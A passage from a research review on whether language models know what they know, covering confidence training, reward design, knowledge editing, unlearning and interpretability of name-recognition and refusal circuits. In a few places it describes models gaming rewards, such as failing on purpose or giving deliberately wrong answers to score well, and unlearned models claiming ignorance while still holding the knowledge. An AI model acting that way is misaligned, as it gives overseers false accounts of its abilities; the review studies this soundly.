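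Nakkiran and colleagues found that preference training can also worsen the calibration of the probabilities behind the answers. In Llama-2-70B, Tian and colleagues found that it generally worsened discrimination as well. These findings don't directly explain the percentages that chat models write, which were often better calibrated than probabilities estimated from their sampled answers. Xia and colleagues found that preference training or reinforcement learning had no consistent effect on the sources of stated confidence. It made content examples relatively more influential in OLMo-7B and a Llama model, but not in the two OLMo2 models.

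Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's chance of being right is $p$, a guess scores $p$ points on average and declining scores zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The one that answers "I don't know" to the other 40 scores 60, and the one that always guesses scores about 64. Developers who select or train models on such scores will favor the one that guesses.

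Rewarding only right answers explains why models answer when they should decline, but this reward ignores any percentage the model writes, so a false "95%" doesn't change the score. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how such a reward affects stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions using a set of paragraphs. They rewarded one version only for right answers and another for both right answers and accurate confidence, then tested both versions on similar questions and on six other datasets.

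| Model | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Rewarding right answers reduced the calibration error on similar questions, but only because the model answered more of them correctly. Its accuracy was 63%, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is what we would get if it wrote 100% after every answer. The figures for the other datasets fit this pattern too. Yet the probabilities of the model's answer tokens still had an AUROC of 0.72 on similar questions, so training had not removed the information about which answers were doubtful,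 but the model didn't express it in its percentages.

### Training models to report their confidence

The reward that Damani and colleagues added is based on the Brier score. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the total reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating $p$ as its confidence. Without the first term, the average at $q = p$ would be $-p(1-p)$, and a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

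This training improved discrimination as well as calibration, so it did more than lower the model's stated confidence. But the model may not have needed to know much about itself. The researchers had removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, and anyone who read the remaining text could often have noticed the gap. The improvement on other datasets is harder to explain this way, although a better sense of how hard questions are in general could have produced it. The model also remained somewhat overconfident on those datasets. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question in different attempts, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

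Training a model on its own record can fail if the record contains too few mistakes. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B and trained it to state a confidence based on how many were right. The planned experiment used only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on false answers. Nearly all the remaining examples had a target confidence of 95%, so the model learned to write 95%, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

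Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. Training with the confidence labels shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of only 0.501, so learning the format was not enough. Before any of this training, a probe on the model's activations already had an AUROC of 0.805, so the activations contained much more information about correctness than the model's stated confidence did.

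The trained model almost always stated its confidence as either 95% or 5%. Its answers were right 77% of the time when it wrote 95% and 22% of the time when it wrote 5%. The percentages separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but they were too extreme. The model's accuracy on trivia also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Cacioli had not planned the second experiment in advance, so it needs replication.

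Park and colleagues trained models to report, yes or no, whether they knew an answer. They made many copies of a model with small random changes to its parameters, scored each copy, and moved the model's parameters toward those of the copies that scored best. A copy earned one point for a right answer and another if its separate yes or no matched the result. A copy that said no and then failed on purpose therefore earned one point, while one that said yes and answered correctly earned two.

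Before training, Qwen2.5 3B answered yes for about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the rates were 71% and 31%, and the gap had grown from 8 percentage points to 39. The gap also grew in the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, although that model answered yes less often overall after training. A uniform rise or fall in confidence can't explain both results. The trained Qwen models had AUROCs of about 0.75, calculated from the probability of "yes".

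The models also did better in a format they were not trained on. When Qwen2.5 3B could reply "I don't know" instead of answering, its choice matched its success or failure on 78% of the questions, up from 60%.

These are real improvements in discrimination, but Park and colleagues did not compare the reports with an outsider's predictions. Information in the question alone could account for most of an AUROC of 0.75, since Seo and colleagues' question-only classifier reached similar values for another model. The improvement carried over to other datasets and languages, which makes shortcuts tied to one dataset less likely, but a better sense of which facts are obscure would also carry over.

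## Whether confidence changes when knowledge is added or removed

An obscure fact is still obscure after a model learns it. If the model then becomes more confident when asked about it, neither general difficulty nor a record of its past results can explain the change. Adding or removing knowledge is therefore the most direct test of what Lindsey calls grounding.

### Taught and untaught questions

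A rise in confidence on the taught questions isn't enough. Finetuning on thousands of confident answers could make a model more confident about everything, so researchers also need questions of the same kind whose answers they don't teach. With $C$ for average confidence, the change that depends on the new knowledge is

$$\Delta = \left(C^{\text{after}}_{\text{taught}} - C^{\text{before}}_{\text{taught}}\right) - \left(C^{\text{after}}_{\text{untaught}} - C^{\text{before}}_{\text{untaught}}\right).$$

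If a model's confidence rises from 20% to 80% on questions it was taught to answer and from 20% to 70% on questions it wasn't, only 10 of the 60 percentage points gained on the taught questions depend on which facts it learned.

Researchers should choose the taught questions at random, so that the taught and untaught sets are equally hard. They should also avoid training the model on whether it knows those answers, since it could memorize the response "yes". They need to measure accuracy on both sets again after finetuning, because finetuning can fail to teach a fact and can damage the model's existing knowledge.

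Name familiarity is harder to control for. Finetuning a model on where a fictional chemist was born also makes her name familiar, which could make the model more confident that it knows her birthday. The best questions about untaught facts would therefore ask about people the model has read about.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

The simplest way to give a model knowledge is to put it in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues asked their largest model, "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" Its P(IK) was 18%, and rose to 78% when they put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. They had trained the predictor only on questions without articles. Relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) across TriviaQA, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

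"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" compared three kinds of hint for school math problems. Good hints came from correct solutions, bad hints came from the model's own solutions that had ended in a wrong answer, and irrelevant hints belonged to other problems. P(IK), the model's estimated probability that it knows the answer, generally rose with more of a good hint. Bad hints partly misled the predictor but led to lower estimates than good ones. Irrelevant hints lowered P(IK), so adding text isn't enough by itself to raise the estimate.

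Fu and colleagues found that such estimates can also change for poor reasons. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether it could answer a question, then placed short texts before 1,460 trivia questions, excluding any text that contained the answer. The score runs from 0 for a sure "no" to 1 for a sure "yes", as in their experiment with partial solutions.

| Text before the question | Average score | Accuracy |
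|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 43.6% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.677 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 39.7% |

Unrelated words cut the score by more than two thirds, although accuracy rose slightly. The largest increase in the score came from false sentences about the topic, which slightly lowered accuracy. The score seems to have depended largely on whether the surrounding text was related to the question. Similarly, wrong fragments strengthened people's feeling of knowing in Koriat's experiments.

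Adding a model's own reasoning helps more. On 440 competition mathematics problems, the trained judgment separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.60 when given only the question and 0.91 when also given the model's full reasoning.

In all these experiments, the added information is in the prompt. Anyone who reads the Idaho article can tell that it answers the rodeo question, so P(IK) could rise even if the model had no access to its own state. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that models may use retained knowledge and knowledge in the prompt in related ways, but testing this requires adding knowledge to the model's parameters, where a reader can't see it.

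### Facts taught by finetuning

Fu and colleagues finetuned seven models on trivia questions and answers. Before and after finetuning, they asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly and compared its confidence score with whether its actual answer was correct. They then trained the finetuned models to judge whether they could answer correctly.

| Model | Accuracy before | Change after factual finetuning | AUROC before | AUROC after factual finetuning | AUROC after judgment training too |
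|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | +2 points | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | +6 points | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | +12 points | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | +7 points | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | +6 points | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | +4 points | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% | +2 points | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

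Factual finetuning made all seven models more accurate but lowered the AUROC of six. Qwen2.5-3B's AUROC fell the most, by 0.220, to near chance. Before finetuning, that model output "yes" for 32% of the questions it got right and 8% of those it got wrong. Afterward, the rates were 14% and 18%.

Qwen2.5-32B became more overconfident, answering yes on 73% of the questions it got wrong, up from 62%. LLaMA-3.1-8B became more cautious, answering no on 25% of the questions it got right, up from 16%.

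These figures come from questions that were not in the finetuning data, so the models hadn't learned the answers during finetuning, though they may have learned to give short answers in the expected form. The table therefore shows that factual finetuning can disturb the link between confidence and accuracy, but not whether confidence rises when a model learns a new fact.

A separate experiment comes closer to testing that. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B the answers to 5,000 questions and tested it on those and on 1,000 untaught ones. After ordinary finetuning, accuracy rose from 68% to 87% on the taught questions but fell from 67% to 55% on the untaught ones. Yet the model predicted that it could answer almost every question, and its AUROC was near chance on both sets. This is the general rise in confidence that researchers use untaught questions to detect. However, its size depends on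 the details of training. Three repeat runs with a larger batch size averaged an AUROC of 0.627 on the untaught questions, compared with 0.519 in the main run.

Fu and colleagues also developed a gentler method. The model writes its own response, the researchers replace only the answer if it is wrong, and training applies only to the words of the answer. This came close to the ideal intervention, since it taught nearly all the chosen facts and left accuracy on the untaught questions almost unchanged. The published error rates imply how often the model said yes:

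| Stage | Accuracy, taught | Said yes, taught | Accuracy, untaught | Said yes, untaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 68.0% | 81% | 67.2% | 81% |
| After learning the facts | 96.6% | 68% | 67.9% | 68% |
| After judgment training | 96.7% | 79% | 69.9% | 71% |

After learning the facts, the model could answer nearly all the taught questions and about two thirds of the untaught ones, but it said yes equally often to both. The rate had fallen by 13 points for each group, so $\Delta$ was about zero. The model had gained more than 1,400 correct answers without becoming any more likely to say it knew them. These figures count only yes and no, so the underlying scores on the taught questions could still have risen without crossing the 0.5 threshold.

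The researchers got a similar result with MEMIT, a method that rewrites chosen facts by calculating changes to a model's parameters. Accuracy on 200 edited facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, but the AUROC on those facts afterward was only 0.553. It was 0.594 before the edit, but the model had only seven right answers at that point, so the apparent drop means little.

### Training the judgment as knowledge changes

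Judgment training improved AUROC in all seven models, but this doesn't show that they had learned to detect new knowledge. Fu and colleagues got similar improvements when they trained the original models' judgment without first teaching them any facts. Both improvements could come from the models getting better at judging how hard questions are in general.

To link the judgment more closely to changing knowledge, they saved copies of the model as it learned the facts and recorded which questions each copy could answer. They then trained one set of added weights to predict these results in every copy. If an early copy fails a question and a later copy answers it, the correct judgment changes from no to yes while the wording stays the same, so a rule based only on the question can't give both answers.

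This training raised AUROC on the untaught questions from 0.603 to 0.770. In a final stage, the model reasons, judges whether it can answer, and then answers or explains why it can't. This stage raised AUROC to 0.809. The model now also said yes to taught questions more often than to untaught ones, by 8 points (last row of the previous table).

That gap is expected if confidence follows knowledge, but it is small next to the 27-point gap in accuracy. It is also ambiguous, because the judgment training used the taught questions. The model could have memorized that they usually end in "yes", or learned to recognize the later copies and say yes more often in all of them. Memorization can't explain the improvement on untaught questions, but general difficulty could. An existing confidence-training method had reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the same questions without any factual update.

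A trained judgment can also go out of date. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B three successive batches of facts and compared a judgment trained once, after the first batch, with one retrained after each batch. On the same 1,000 untaught questions, the AUROC of the fixed judgment fell from 0.798 to 0.754, and the share of wrongly answered questions that received a yes rose from 46% to 75%. With retraining, the AUROC stayed near 0.80 and that share fell to about 20%. Accuracy on these questions stayed between 64% and 66%, so the fixed judgment's increase in confidence was unjustified. It still ranked the questions fairly well, as we would expect if much of the judgment reflected their general difficulty.

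Judgment training did not always work, either. Two LLaMA-2 models stayed at an AUROC of 0.500 after it.

The trained judgment may have relied partly on answer consistency. On 1,149 questions where all 16 sampled answers were wrong, its average score was 0.413 when the answers varied most and 0.808 when the model nearly always repeated the same wrong answer. Successful teaching should make a model's answers more consistent, so a judgment based on consistency could rise as the model learns, without any separate check of whether the answer is true. But the overall correlation between consistency and score was only 0.24, so consistency explains a small part of the variation.

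To find the layers involved in the judgment, Fu and colleagues also corrupted the model's representation of a question's subject, restored the activations one layer at a time, and measured how far the original yes or no returned. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect peaked at layers 20 and 21 of 28 under six different wordings of the request. Earlier research on other models had located factual recall about a third of the way through the network. The later peak suggests that the judgment comes after recall, but a signal for writing "yes" or "no" might appear in late layers anyway because they are close to the output. The researchers caution that the location depends on the prompt and the intervention, and that the result does not establish a single place where the model judges itself.

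### Invented facts

Invented facts offer a cleaner test, because a model can't have read them before and can't infer from human writing which of them it will learn. Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half the questions in FictionalQA, a dataset about fictional events. They then trained it to report whether it knew the answers to ordinary trivia questions, and left the fictional questions out of this training.

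They measured discrimination with a version of d′:

$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{yes rate when right}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{yes rate when wrong}).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate to a position on a bell curve, and a difference of zero between the two positions means no discrimination. For example, yes rates of 71% and 31% give a difference of about 1.05.

| Stage | Accuracy on fictional questions | Discrimination | Reports that matched the result |
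|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.45% | 0.23 | 76.18% |
| After learning the facts | 51.64% | 0.20 | 53.92% |
| After training on trivia reports | 51.09% | 0.65 | 48.97% |

As in the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, learning the facts did not by itself improve the model's reports. Park and colleagues argue that the later rise to 0.65 shows that the reports are linked to the new knowledge. The design supports their argument well, because the wording could hardly reveal which half the model had learned.

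The last column casts doubt on the result. Always answering no would be accurate 48.91% of the time, the share of questions the model got wrong, and the trained model scored 48.97%. Unless the table contains an error, these figures fit a discrimination of 0.65 only if the model answered yes for roughly one in a thousand of the questions it got right and an even smaller share of those it got wrong. The apparent improvement would then depend on very few yes answers, and the reports would be nearly useless at the model's ordinary threshold for answering yes.

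There is better evidence that a model's probabilities depend on what it has learned than that its reports do. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had six randomly chosen attributes, including a birthplace and a university. At first, the models learned only how common each attribute value was. A model at this stage completes a sentence about someone's university by spreading its probability over all the universities in proportion to their frequency, which is the right level of uncertainty without any knowledge of the person.

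When the models started to learn about particular people, they also started to hallucinate about people they had never seen, overconfidently giving high probabilities to wrong attributes. But they were still less confident about unseen people than about those in the training data. Because the names and attributes were random, this difference must come from what the models had learned, not from general difficulty. However, it is a difference between groups, and the models weren't asked to report it.

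When Zucchet and colleagues finetuned the models on new people, knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people only partly prevented the loss.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that this damage can affect facts absent from the finetuning data. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about a group of invented people, then finetuned it on four types of question, such as what someone studied. When all the questions of one type were about people the model had never encountered, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on other types of question and on questions about real entities.

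These results give some support to Schulman's argument that finetuning a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. They also suggest a mechanism involving attention, which a model uses to draw information from earlier tokens. After learning the new facts, the model attended less to the person's name when it began its answer. Training on a small amount of known material at the end largely repaired the damage. Dang and colleagues measured accuracy and attention but not confidence. Their results still matter for tests of confidence, because when a model becomes less sure of an old fact after finetuning, it may also have become less likely to recall that fact correctly.

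### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

Even for a single invented fact, a model's ability to recall the answer can differ from its ability to recognize it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 such facts, including that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari", using training text that contained only statements. They then tested whether the models could name the cure, accept it when someone proposed it, and reject a wrong one.

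All eight models learned to verify the answers before they could recall them. The gap between the two abilities usually closed with more training, but remained in the smaller Phi-4 model. When training continued on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while verification declined more gradually.

During such a gap, even a model with perfect self-knowledge should give a high P(True) to the proposed cure but a low P(IK) for naming it, like someone who can't recall a name but would recognize it. A model that based its P(IK) on how well it could recognize the answer would be overconfident. Recognition can appear before recall even if both draw on the same stored knowledge, because a faint association may be enough to choose between yes and no but not to produce an unfamiliar name.

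Davidson and colleagues then rewrote the training sentences to give each question a new answer. When asked to recall the answer, the models gave the new one, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The new sentences didn't include any statement that the old answer was wrong. Training a model to give a new answer therefore doesn't necessarily remove its confidence in the old one.

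### Whether models admit to forgetting

Unlearning is training that tries to remove chosen knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. If confidence depends on knowledge, a model that has lost a fact should say it doesn't know it. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested this on questions about potentially dangerous biology. They counted how often models declined to answer or expressed uncertainty, and how often the models did so again when asked a second time.

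| Unlearning method | Declined at first | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.85% | 1.53% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.41% | 26.17% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% |

RMU pushes a model's activations in a random direction when the model processes text about the chosen topic. Gu and colleagues found that it removed the knowledge effectively and preserved the model's other abilities, but the model declined to answer even less often than before and tended to invent answers instead. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks, the model made up a description of the drug.

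This is evidence that losing knowledge does not automatically lead a model to report ignorance. But a model with disrupted activations may differ from one that never learned the facts, because the disruption could also damage whatever signal the model uses to detect that it lacks them.

Training a model to say "I don't know" produced many more refusals, but more than half of them disappeared when the researchers asked again. When they used this training as the unlearning method itself, the model said it didn't know but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material, so it had learned to withhold the knowledge.

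ReVa, Gu and colleagues' own method, pushes the activations toward a pattern recorded when the model declined to answer. The model's refusals were more stable with ReVa, but this isn't good evidence of self-knowledge either, since a model could get the same score by learning to decline whenever it recognized the topic.

Multiple-choice tests can be misleading too. Some unlearned models often chose "I don't know" when it was the fifth option, but chose "I like the weather in California" about as often when that replaced it. When the researchers shuffled the options, one of these models chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance.

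The activations of a model that has lost knowledge might resemble those of a model that never had it. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, made three models unlearn easy science questions and trained probes to predict which questions the altered models would get right. They then applied these probes to the original models on hard science questions, either before or after the model answered. The three models, two sets of questions and two timings gave 12 comparisons with probes trained on the original models.

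The Brier score improved in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but AUROC improved in only 4. For Llama-3.1-8B, which got 25% of the graduate-level questions right, the Brier score of the probe used before the model answered improved from 0.719 to 0.490, while that probe's AUROC rose only from 0.550 to 0.597. The probes mostly became less overconfident, without getting much better at separating the questions the models could answer from those they couldn't.

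The choice of training questions could explain some of this. The probes were trained on science questions that the models had unlearned and commonsense questions that they hadn't, so a probe could have learned to give lower confidence to all science questions. Hager and colleagues also added random noise to the models' attention layers, which doesn't target any particular fact. Probes trained this way improved the Brier score in 11 of the 12 comparisons, so a probe can give lower confidence on hard questions without detecting which facts are missing.

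## How models recognize names they know

A chat model may answer "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?" but decline to answer "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?", because Batkin is an invented name. The model must process the two names differently. Finding that internal difference would help explain how a model's knowledge could affect its reports without the model first writing that knowledge out.

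Much of the search relies on sparse autoencoders. At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild this list as a sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j.$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, $a_j$ is how strongly that direction is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalizes the number of nonzero $a_j$, so only a few directions are active on any one token. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, or feature, and many are active on one recognizable kind of text. Researchers can test what a latent does by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations, which is called steering, and observing how the output changes.

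### Two latents in Gemma 2

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed account of how models recognize names. They had Google's Gemma 2 models complete statements about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They labeled an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels were therefore based on the model's own answers, though some of the correct ones could have been guesses.

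For each latent, the researchers subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. They then chose the latents that scored best on their worst category, which ruled out any that worked only for one category, such as basketball players. One latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, latents for unknown names were active more often and latents for known names less often.

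Steering with these latents changed whether the chat version of the model declined to answer. Adding the unknown-name direction made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it declined to discuss without steering. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

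The dictionary came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues infer that finetuning repurposed an existing signal. Such a signal is useful during pretraining, which rewards a model for being less certain about unfamiliar people. Google's finetuning data for Gemma 2 included examples that encourage refusals. Linking refusal to the existing signal for unfamiliar names would be an easy way to generalize from those examples to new questions.

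The directions also affect recall. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, first gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads move attributes, such as a song's performer, from that token to where the answer begins. These later heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. The unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to known names, and the known-name direction increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore both encourage a refusal and reduce the information available to support an answer.

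Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew a particular player or movie. Steering the signal toward "unknown" for known names made "yes" less likely, and steering it toward "known" for unknown names made "yes" slightly more likely. The signal can therefore influence what the model says about its own knowledge. But without steering, the model favored "yes" even for unknown names, so its answers reflected the signal poorly.

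In another Gemma chat model, the activity of one latent before the model began its answer separated questions the model would answer correctly from those it would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this latent was active on passages about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The model could have learned the concept of something being unknown from human writing, but not which questions to apply it to.

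### Declining by default

Researchers who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic, found a circuit (a set of connected features) that makes the model decline to answer by default. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant turn on a group of "can't answer" features. A name also turns on "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. If the model recognizes the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups.

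For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate the known-answer features, which suppress the model's default of declining to answer, and the model answers "Basketball". Nothing suppresses that default for Michael Batkin, so the model apologizes that it can't find a record of him. Without the chat format, the same model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. Weakening these features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty. But turning on the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is only a partial explanation.

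### A familiar name without the needed fact

This circuit can also cause a confident mistake. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Karpathy works on deep learning but did not write that paper. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name one.

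Karpathy's name activated several of the known-entity and known-answer features, though less strongly than Jordan's did. These suppressed the can't-answer features, even though the model apparently had no particular paper to recall. The model then named a famous deep learning paper, which was a plausible guess. When the researchers weakened the known-answer features enough, the model declined to answer. The features seem to have predicted from the name alone that an answer would be available.

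Recognizing a name, holding the requested fact and giving the right answer can come apart in several ways:

| Case | Recognizes the name? | Holds the fact? | Answers correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes | Apparently not | No |
| A known fact, missed because of the prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| A lucky guess about an unfamiliar building's country | No | No | Yes |

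The third case is common enough that researchers study it separately. *HACK* (2025) induced such errors by changing the prompt, for example by introducing two students preparing for a general knowledge test. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a semantic illusion if the model can correctly answer the same question, or an equivalent one, without further training.

Models can recognize far more names than they can describe correctly. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models to describe famous, obscure and invented people and places in one sentence. Even in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, measures of the activations before the answer separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95. But that model described none of 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the three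 larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19 athletes. Strict grading, which could count a cut-off answer as wrong, explains part of this, but under a more lenient standard the totals for the four models were still 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement.

For unfamiliar names, whether a model declines also depends on what the question asks. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about invented subjects in 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a star's constellation. For each relation, they measured how well a single formula, $o = Ws + b$, could turn the model's representation $s$ of a real subject into its representation $o$ of the correct answer. The better the formula worked, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining,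 with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For example, a model answered "Scorpius" when asked about the constellation of the invented star Bolo-03459.

Lu and colleagues suggest that such a formula can produce a plausible answer for any subject, real or not, which makes the missing fact harder to detect. The evidence is a correlation across only 15 relations, and the number of plausible answers may explain part of it, since there are far fewer constellations than possible chief executives. Still, the relation would not matter if an unfamiliar name alone were enough to trigger a refusal.

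### Wrong answers that resemble recall

A familiar name can also lead a model to the wrong fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) attributes errors in questions about scientists to specific associations, such as those between a scientist and an institution or award. The paper also tested whether models prefer famous names in general. In every setting, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one. In one Claude setting, the error rate was 17.4% in these cases and 34.2% otherwise.

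*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* examined what such errors look like inside a model. A model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with the city. For an unfamiliar name such as Brenda Johnston, it might just guess "Portland". To separate these kinds of error, the study blocked attention from the name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. It called an error associated if they changed more than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

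The study then tested how well several measures separated each kind of error from correct answers:

| Measure | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All four measures detected guesses about unfamiliar subjects well. None reliably detected associated errors, and answer-token probability was no better than chance at detecting them. The study concludes that the activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

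Some of this resemblance comes from how the study sorted the errors, because it counted an error as associated only if the error depended on the name more than a typical correct answer did. But the study also altered the activations at the name and at the last token, and both mattered about as much for associated errors as for correct answers, which the sorting did not guarantee. The probe's 0.69 is also above chance, so the activations contain some information about which associations are false.

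Associated errors are hard to train away. After being trained to decline questions that led to unassociated errors, LLaMA declined 82% of new questions of that kind. It declined 28% of the questions that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it did not distinguish between these two groups. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for them only to 33%.

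### Whether models rely on these signals

Steering shows that a direction can change a model's behavior, but not that the model normally uses it. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as large as the activations. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated this on 400 questions about unknown entities, and the smaller Gemma model's refusal rate rose from 33% to 79%. When they set the unknown-name latent near the top of its normal range, the rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

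They then paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped the latent's values within each pair. If the latent controlled refusals, giving a known name the value from an unknown one should make the model decline about as often as it does for unknown names. The swap produced only 12% of the difference in refusal rates between known and unknown names, a result also compatible with no effect.

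A similar test of the known-name latent used games and other entities with two names, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". The model's answers were 11.2 percentage points more accurate when the question used the common name instead of the rare one. Copying all the activations at the last token of the common name into the question with the rare name recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the latent's value recovered none. This means the activations at that token contained the information that helped recall, but this latent did not.

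Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names. Llama 3.1 8B refused questions about unknown entities 45 percentage points more often than questions about known ones. Giving known names the values of unknown names along this direction produced 89% of that difference, while giving unknown names the values of known ones removed only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. In Llama, the normal values for unknown names were therefore nearly enough to cause refusals, but other parts of the network could apparently sustain refusals without them.

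Other attempts to use recognition signals have had mixed results:

- *Gemma 2 2B.* Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, trained probes that perfectly separated questions about real entities from questions about invented ones, such as the country Norlandia. But adding the average difference between the two groups' activations made refusals rarer. Strengthening a latent that responded to 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones had no effect on refusals.
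- *Qwen3.6-27B.* Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a latent that separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with it did not improve the model's refusals. Removing 200 features raised the share of wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77%.
- *Gemma 4 12B.* Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered with a familiarity direction and raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering the other way reduced refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up biographies for them. Random directions of the same size only produced broken text. The steering acted throughout the answer, so it doesn't show that the model's normal recognition of the name controls its refusals.

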